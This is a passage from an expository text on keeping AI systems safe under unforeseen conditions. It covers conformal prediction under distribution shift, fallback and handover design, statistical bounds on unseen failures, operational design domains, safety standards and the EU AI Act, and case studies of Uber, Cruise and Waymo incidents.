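The guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that every order of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the intervals will then be wide. But if new samples come from a different kind of concrete, their errors may nearly all be larger than the old ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

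Even with exchangeable data, the 95% is an average. Coverage could be 98% for nine-tenths of the samples and 70% for the rest. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that the 95% also averages over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a margin that is too small.

For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels instead of an interval. If the labels come from a fixed list of diseases, the set can't include a disease missing from that list, so coverage for patients with a new disease is zero.

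### What weighted and adaptive versions recover

Under covariate shift, developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble those in the new setting. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability of an input in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out the calculation. Each old error counts in proportion to its weight, and the new input also receives a share, which the method places at infinity because its error is unknown:

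$$p_{n+1}(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)}$$

If this share exceeds $\alpha$, the interval becomes infinite and the system in effect abstains. For example, if the 99 calibration weights add up to 99 and the new input has a weight of 10, its share is $10/109$, or about 9%. If $\alpha$ is 5%, the system gives no useful answer.

The method assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ has not changed and that the developers know the weights. The invoices with British and American dates break the first assumption. The two sets look identical, so every weight is 1, and the method keeps giving the same intervals although the right answers have changed. In practice, developers rarely know the weights, and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the case of estimated weights as an open problem.

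Other versions of conformal prediction need different assumptions. One handles label shift, according to *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026). *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) gives a guarantee for new mixtures of known groups, such as patients from hospitals already in the calibration data, if a classifier can identify the groups as well as is theoretically possible. The guarantee does not cover a patient from a new kind of hospital. For gradual drift, developers can give recent errors more weight, but this does little for the first cases after a sudden change.

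*Adaptive conformal inference* instead changes the permitted error rate after every case. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the interval missed the right answer at time $t$ and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

With a target of $\alpha = 0.05$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, one miss lowers the permitted rate from 5% to about 4.5%, which widens the next interval. A success raises it by only 0.025 percentage points. Adding up the changes over $T$ cases gives

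$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The permitted rate cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the interval includes every possible value and never misses, so the rate rises. At 1 or above, the interval is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. After 10,000 cases, the average miss rate will therefore be within two percentage points of 5%, no matter how the data change.

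This approach doesn't require the data to be exchangeable, but the system must learn the right answer soon after each prediction. That is possible in weather forecasting, but a doctor may wait years to find out whether a tumour returns. The guarantee also holds only over the long run, so misses can cluster just after a change, when they may do the most harm.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods for producing such intervals on seven engineering data sets. On new data similar to the training data, the conformal methods' intervals covered at least 94.6% of the right answers in every data set. Under severe shifts, such as concrete older than any in the training data or a type of engine fault the model had not been trained on, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%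 for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

The twelfth, a weighted conformal method, kept close to 95% coverage on the inputs it answered, but it declined to answer 85% of all inputs. It abstained just as often when given the exact weights. Its answers were also sometimes unreliable, and for concrete its intervals contained the right value only 67% of the time. Abstaining is reasonable when the calibration data contain no information about the new setting, but another system or a person then has to handle most of the cases.

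### Stopping, slowing down and handing over

Declining to act has consequences when a machine is in motion. The simplest fallback is to stop. Another is to continue with reduced operation, such as a lower speed or fewer functions. A car that slows from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour cuts its braking distance by almost two-thirds, which gives it more room for error around an object it cannot identify. On a motorway, however, a very slow car is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

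A handover to a person takes time because the person has to notice the request, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. If this takes five seconds, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels almost 140 metres. The system therefore has to keep driving safely until the person is ready, even though it requested the handover because it may be unable to do so.

People's first attempts can also fail. In one of Gamage and colleagues' altered games, an air current that had pushed objects up began pushing them down. Players usually noticed the change during the first task. They solved 59% of all four tasks and 78% of the last two, which implies about 40% of the first two. They learned quickly compared with the programs, but a driver who takes over just before a collision has only one attempt, and may still get the blame if it fails.

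Remote staff can help a vehicle that has already stopped if enough of them are free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for replies and added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that the company then directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

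Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", since Waymo could not help so many vehicles at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. The company had foreseen a dark traffic light, but does not seem to have prepared for so many at the same time.

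The number of operators can look sufficient until a blackout. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If the requests are independent, about ten cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 do only about 0.2% of the time, so 20 operators seem plenty. But if a blackout leaves 100 cars needing help at once, 80 have to wait. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law and policy, notes that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve when a company treats each vehicle as independent. Waymo later updated its software to let the cars cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for help, but it also makes safety depend more on each car's own decisions.

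### Why no fallback is always safe

Stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing or in a burning tunnel, and impossible for an aircraft in flight. Pulling over can also do harm. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis blocking roads after an earthquake, flood or fire. The San Francisco blackout also disrupted mobile networks, so a disaster can cut off remote help when many cars need it.

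The best choice depends on facts that the system may have got wrong. Suppose that a confused car is either on an ordinary street or on a railway crossing, and give each outcome an invented cost:

| | Ordinary street | Railway crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 100 |
| Drive on slowly | 10 | 1 |

If $p$ is the probability that the car is on the crossing, the expected loss is $1 + 99p$ for stopping and $10 - 9p$ for driving on. Stopping is better only if $p$ is below $1/12$, or about 8%. To choose correctly, the car needs a reasonable estimate of where it is, but it may need a fallback because its perception is faulty.

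Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the fallback its own information, such as a map of railway crossings and a separate position sensor. This works only for the dangers they put on the map. They can also keep the system out of places where stopping is dangerous, but they have to identify those places beforehand.

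## Estimating how much has not yet been seen

Engineers can use statistics to partly quantify dangers that nobody has thought of. They can put an upper limit on how frequent a failure could be even if it has never happened, and estimate the probability that the next case will be of a kind nobody has recorded.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability $p$ on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A long clean run would be very unlikely if $p$ were large, so it counts as evidence against large values. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

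$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. If a delivery robot has gone down 1,000 ramps without slipping, the bound is 3 slips per 1,000 ramps. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 1,000 ramps are too few to show it. One slip would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two to about $6.3/n$.

The 95% means that if engineers applied the method to many systems, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular robot slips fewer than 3 times in 1,000 may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the engineers knew about the robot beforehand.

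### Miles without a death

The best-known application is to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far these cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

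This is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human one, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, and would also need other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies.

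### What robotaxi mileage can settle

Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which is about the first of those figures. By its own comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large.

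The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and the rule of three indicates how much each of these zeros is worth:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
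| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is far below the human rate in Los Angeles, just below it in Austin, and above it in Atlanta. An average human driver who covered the same distance in Atlanta would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record.

How Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers remains unsettled. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the target of 275 million, but that target applies only to a record without deaths. *Data*, a newspaper article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, reports one death in a crash involving a Waymo car between June 2025 and May 2026. The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so this death counts too, and it raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The human rate also covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical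 test of deaths.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but outside researchers have found similar ones. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, uses the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. It counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

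Insurance claims provide another check. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% less frequent than for human drivers overall and 90% less frequent than for drivers of the newest cars.

Robotaxis are often empty, which complicates comparisons of injury rates because a crash cannot hurt a passenger who is not there. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that the driverless car was empty in 52% of its crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had an occupant, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. Empty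 cars affect how severe a crash is, but they cannot explain why Waymo has fewer crashes. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle were down 82% as well.

There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers on the streets where they operate. But "average" includes drivers who are drunk or half asleep, and the cars may compare less well with someone sober and attentive. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to include, and its cities have hardly any snow. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies, because they do not publish their mileage.

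### Kinds seen exactly once

A crash rate covers all causes together. It does not tell engineers how many of the situations still to come will be of a kind they have never recorded. The *Good-Turing estimate* does. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codes. If $n$ is the number of observations and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

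$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

The reason is that if the observations are shuffled, the last one is of a new kind only if no other observation is of that kind. This is true of $N_1$ of the $n$ observations, so the chance that the last one is of a new kind is $N_1/n$. The next observation should be about as likely to be of a new kind as the last.

Suppose field workers have sorted 10,000 items from stream nets, and 40 kinds of item turned up exactly once. The estimate is $40/10{,}000$, or 0.4%, so they should expect about four items of unseen kinds in the next 1,000. The figure is approximate, since another 10,000 items could easily have included 30 or 50 kinds that appeared only once. It also doesn't measure harm, because a new kind of beetle counts the same as a broken bottle.

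The great strength of the estimate is that it doesn't require anyone to guess how many kinds exist, but it leaves open how the 0.4% is divided up. There might be about 40 unseen kinds, each making up one item in 10,000, or 40,000 unseen kinds, each making up one item in ten million. Either stream would produce about 40 kinds seen once. After another 10,000 items, the chance that the next item is of a new kind would fall to about 0.15% in the first stream but remain almost 0.4% in the second.

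The number of kinds seen exactly twice helps distinguish the two streams. The first stream would have about 20 of these among its rare kinds, and the second would have almost none. If nearly all the rare kinds in a record have appeared only once, new kinds will keep appearing for some time as more data is collected.

### The heavy tail

The same difference determines whether developers can make a system safe by fixing each problem as it appears. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both drive a billion miles in testing.

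The first car has 100 possible kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The developers see only 1% of them, and after fixing those, the car still meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

In general, let $K$ equally common kinds of surprise have a total rate of $\lambda$ per mile. A given kind fails to appear in $m$ miles with probability $e^{-\lambda m/K}$. If developers fix every kind they have seen, the rate that remains is

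$$\lambda_{\text{left}} = \lambda\, e^{-\lambda m/K}$$

With $\lambda m = 1{,}000$, the exponent is $-10$ for the first car and $-0.01$ for the second. The first car would drive about 22 billion miles between surprises, while the second would be almost as dangerous as before.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very many rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide because nobody knows how heavy the tail of real traffic is. The example also assumes that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. But a car that has learned to slow down for any unidentified object moving at the speed of a bicycle will slow down for a Onewheel and for many things not yet invented. If each of the roughly 1,000 fixes to the second car also covered 49 other kinds, with no overlap, the fixes would remove half the risk and double the distance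 between surprises. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, also says that working out whole classes of unusual situations from road data will help.

Waymo's record is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. The company argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the difficult situations that people face. This is reasonable for situations that come up regularly in 271 million miles, but one that occurs once every 100 billion miles would probably not have happened yet. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, puts more hope in remote assistance, since a person can deal with a situation that nobody anticipated. But the San Francisco blackout showed that this works only while there are enough people to answer the cars' requests.

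### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate both treat observations as independent draws from an unchanging source. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake at the same time. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Koopman's point that computer drivers lose the independence that comes from human drivers varying in how they react.

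Dependence between trials also makes a record seem to contain more evidence than it does. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 junctions in each of 30 snowfalls without a crash. If these were 300,000 independent trials, the bound would be 0.001% per junction. But if the outcome depends mainly on how wet and deep the snow is, there have effectively been only 30 trials, and the chance of a crash in the next snowfall could be as high as 10%.

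Any extrapolation from tests also assumes that the future will be like the past, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A Good-Turing estimate from chest X-rays taken in 2019 could have been entirely correct for that year, but it would have given no warning of COVID-19, because such an estimate covers only the kinds of case that already exist.

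The Good-Turing estimate also needs a fixed way of sorting cases into kinds. If engineers use kinds as specific as "child on a red scooter at dusk", nearly every observation will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%, whereas if they record only "road user", it will be zero. Both estimates are correct but not very useful. A sensible scheme groups cases that call for the same precaution. Engineers should choose the scheme before they count, because otherwise they can lower the estimate by merging categories.

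Software updates are a more difficult problem. Strictly, the record of an old version is no evidence about a new one, and $n$ should go back to zero. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because, it says, splitting them up would leave too little data for each. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release that stayed in use for six weeks would cover about 24 million. If it had no serious-injury crashes, the upper bound on their rate would be about 0.125 per million miles, below the human rate of 0.21. For deaths, the bound would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Pooling is reasonable if an update changes little, but the mileage cannot establish that. Waymo relies on separate tests of each release before it goes into use.

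### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

The calculations so far have used only the record of operation, which provides little assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if a system has run for $n$ hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is only about 50%. Critical systems on airliners must not fail more than about once in a billion hours, or around 115,000 years.

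Aircraft engineers get around this by examining the design as well. Suppose that their examination makes them 95% sure that the system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. Call this probability $\theta$. If there is such a fault, let the chance of failure in each hour be $p$. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ clean hours the chance of another $m$ is

$$\frac{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n+m}}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n}}$$

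The engineers do not know $p$, so they use the value that gives the worst result, an approach called *conservative Bayesian inference*. If they are 95% sure that there is no fault ($\theta = 0.95$), the chance of another $n$ hours without failure is at least 98.7%, and the chance of another $10n$ hours is at least 96.4%. If they are only 50% sure, the figures drop to 83% and 60%. Most of the confidence therefore comes from examining the design, and the clean record adds a little.

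The method also allows a gradual release. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that will run for a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are in use. About 10,000 hours of testing would then be enough to begin, and each year of failure-free operation would support greater use in the next. Koopman has criticised this approach when it rests on tests and experience alone, and objects that it exposes the first users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it does, but consider it ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. The method still assumes that the world is stable and that updates do not change the system in ways that matter.

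Justifying the 95% is the hard part for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby think machine learning cannot currently be understood well enough to rule out faults, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment. They prefer to surround the network with simpler components that can overrule it, and to apply the calculation to those. A speed limiter is simple enough to analyse, but a component that has to recognise a pedestrian usually needs machine learning itself.

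## Stating in advance where a system may operate

Aircraft engineers can look for faults in a design because somebody has first written down the conditions it must withstand. Developers of AI systems try to specify operating conditions in a similar way. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that developers can sometimes make the strong claim that whatever a system has learned to do will be safe within a limited set of conditions. But this claim depends on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true.

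### The operational design domain

An *operational design domain* (ODD) is a written statement of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a self-driving car, it usually covers the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. The ODD for a delivery robot might limit it to paved footpaths in one town, in daylight, above 3°C and in no more than light rain. The company must then keep the robot indoors when it snows, instead of having to show that it can handle snow.

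A narrow domain can remove whole categories of problem. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with pedestrians but not if it runs on an isolated track.

The system also has to recognise when it is outside its domain, and developers need evidence that it does this reliably. A thermometer and a map are enough to check temperature and location. Recognising "light rain" or "no roadworks" requires perception, which may be the weakest part of the system. Conditions can also change during a journey, so a car designed for dry motorways needs a fallback for when it starts to snow.

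An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions in which a system may operate, but not everything that can happen in those conditions. A mattress can fall off a van on a dry road in daylight, and most automated cars' ODDs include those conditions, so engineers still have to work out what could go wrong within the domain.

### Listing hazards and setting margins

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), an established method, engineers ask what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. For example, the delivery robot's camera software might report whether the path is clear. The robot may hit a child if the report is late or wrong, and it may stop in a doorway and trap a wheelchair user inside if the report is absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that studies of AI need additional prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is biased".

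Engineers then change the design to remove or reduce each hazard, and repeat the analysis because the change may add new hazards. For example, an added fire suppression system can itself fail. They also have to consider components that work as specified but interact in unexpected ways. Bloomfield and Rushby blame such interactions for many of the worst recent accidents. Engineers can look for them using *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, which treats operators and organisations as part of the system. Researchers who applied it to a prescription-monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

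For hazards that remain, engineers set a safety margin. A car travelling at speed $v$ that takes time $t$ to react and then brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, with a reaction time of half a second, stops in about 23 metres on a dry road (deceleration $a = 6$ metres per second squared) and 39 metres on a wet one ($a = 3$). A margin of 40 metres covers both. On spilt oil, where $a$ might be 1, the car needs over 100 metres. The margin protects people only if the engineers thought of the surface or allowed for one equally slippery.

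A car can also keep its safety margin only because someone else prevented an accident. In an example from Dietterich, a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no problem. Dietterich calls this a *counterfactual near miss* because the car would have violated its margin if the pedestrian had not moved.

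### The four areas of ISO 21448

A car can be dangerous even if nothing in it is broken. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the intended design cannot cope with a situation, or because people misuse the car in a foreseeable way. It calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF). The standard divides the situations a car may meet into four areas:

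| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a parked van on a dry street | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a man in a chicken costume, for whom the car stops anyway | Area 3: an advertisement on a bus that the car mistakes for an open road |

The examples are invented, and developers could list the two in the bottom row only after someone had encountered them. "Known" means known to the developers, so a known situation can still be unfamiliar to the model, like the wet leaves that a company had listed but never tested.

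Engineers know what to test in Area 2. They can recreate low sun, change the sensors or the software, and repeat the test until the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot write a test for a situation in Area 3 until they find one, so they have to search by driving long distances, varying simulations at random and studying crash records. Each discovery moves a situation from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix then moves it to Area 1. Under the standard, developers need not eliminate Area 3, but they must argue that the risk left in it is acceptably low.

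Bloomfield and Rushby say these experiments are often massive but still incomplete. Some critics want developers to add *formal methods*, mathematical proofs that can in principle cover every case within a given context. But someone must first describe that context, and the description may leave something out.

Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin (2023), in *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds*, object that developers test self-driving cars in closed simulations but deploy them in an open world. They propose programs that generate rare scenes from ordinary objects, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A car may identify the lights correctly and then brake on a motorway, which is dangerous. These programs would help to find such unusual combinations, but they are less useful for objects that nobody has put into the generator.

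### Safety cases, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, consisting of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. The top claim for the delivery robot might be that it will injure someone less than once in a million journeys within its ODD. Supporting claims would be that it detects people in time, that it can stop on every permitted surface, and that it does not leave its domain. Braking tests would be evidence that it can stop, but only on the surfaces tested. If the ODD permits surfaces covered in wet leaves and nobody tested them, a reviewer can find that gap before it leads to an accident.

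UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It gives developers long lists of matters their argument must address and requires independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles. It also has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a car keeps at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often gets closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong. Developers can therefore discover a mistaken assumption before anyone is injured.

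ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It extends the safety argument to the selection of training data, the training and testing of the model, and monitoring after release. Developers have to work out what the car might do as a result of a weakness in the model. For example, if the training data contain few people lying down, developers should ask whether the car could run someone over and what else would prevent it.

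Kroll and Berzins wrote in 2022 that safety cases for AI were "ad hoc". The two documents give safety cases a more regular form, but a well-organised case can still be wrong. The developers who write a safety case usually want to release the product, so the case needs reviewers who try to refute it.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies similar ideas to *high-risk* systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Its counterpart to the ODD is the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use.

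The provider must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a hospital might well use a fracture detector sold for adults on a 15-year-old at night, when no specialist is on duty. The provider must consider this even if the manual limits the product to adults.

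Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
- evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate other risks that appear in data collected after the sale;
- adopt measures against the risks, so that those remaining are acceptable.

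A disease that nobody could have foreseen would not have to be on the list at the time of sale, but the provider would have to deal with the problem once it appeared in monitoring data. Article 15 also requires robustness, meaning that a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backup plans. Backup plans are useful against surprises because they can work even if nobody predicted what would trigger them. However, the Act does not state how much resilience is enough.

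These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay was partly to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Self-driving cars are mostly outside these articles because the EU regulates them under its vehicle approval rules.

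### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in its *Vehicle Automation Report* that the crash site was about 400 feet (120 metres) from a junction. Its full findings are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

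The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away. Firm braking would have stopped it in about 40 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian or established where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby list the labels it gave her, which switched between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown". By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. It was also designed not to use emergency braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied instead on the human operator, who was looking at her phone.

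Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". People and bicycles are common on roads, so neither is likely to have been new to the system. The combination may have been, but the reports do not establish what the training data contained. The circumstance was still foreseeable, because people often cross roads away from crossings.

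Uber had foreseen the risk in general terms, but its design did not account for this particular kind of pedestrian. The company knew that its experimental system had limitations, and the NTSB concluded that it had not adequately managed this "anticipated safety risk". Knowing about the limitations was enough to justify an independent emergency brake. The Volvo that Uber had modified came with one, but Uber switched it off without fully replacing it.

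The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. But Kroll and Berzins cite extensive research showing that people often supervise automation poorly, partly because their attention fades. Uber could therefore have foreseen the operator's failure as well as the software's.

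### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres).

In the recall report it filed the following month, Cruise explained that the software had misidentified the crash as a side impact. The software chose its response by the type of collision, so it had the car pull over to get out of traffic when the car should have stayed still. Cruise had considered in advance what a car should do after a crash, but this precaution only worked if the software identified the crash correctly. The company estimated that, before it changed the software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

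Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. Probably none would have, so the situation was very likely unfamiliar to the system. They would still expect training to include other objects under the wheels, such as traffic cones. The exact sequence of events seems to have been unforeseen, and it would be harsh to demand that anyone predict it. But a developer could easily foresee that a person might be under the car after a collision, and that possibility is enough to justify checking before the car moves.

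### Waymo's gates, floods and roadworks

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 robotaxis because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives two possible reasons, how the system detected the object or how it responded, but does not assign individual collisions to either. The regulator cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, all without injuries.

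Waymo states that it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when the regulator began its investigation in May 2024. From at least that point, Waymo foresaw further collisions. It could also have foreseen the earlier ones, because chains have long been hung across car park entrances, even if thin chains are hard for sensors to detect. The report does not state whether anyone at Waymo had considered chains before the first collision.

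Waymo's later recalls show that a car can recognise a situation and still respond badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns 3,067 cars, some of which stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its warning lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed the cars not to obstruct buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, and some cars then treated themselves as obstructing the bus. Waymo had foreseen encounters with school buses but seems to have missed how the update would interact with the older feature. The fix may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator began to examine the fix in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo says its cars have received no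 citations for such incidents since March 2026.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-an-hour road, slowed down and drove in. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company narrowed the approved scope of operation the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This reduced the danger before Waymo had a final software fix.

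Changing the ODD works less well if nobody knows exactly where the danger is. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered motorway construction zones because they either did not recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving, updated the software and resumed in June. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the recall filings, reports eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed its scope of operation on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, when the company already knew of the hazard. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then banned the cars from its motorways and that Waymo stopped using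 motorways throughout the country.

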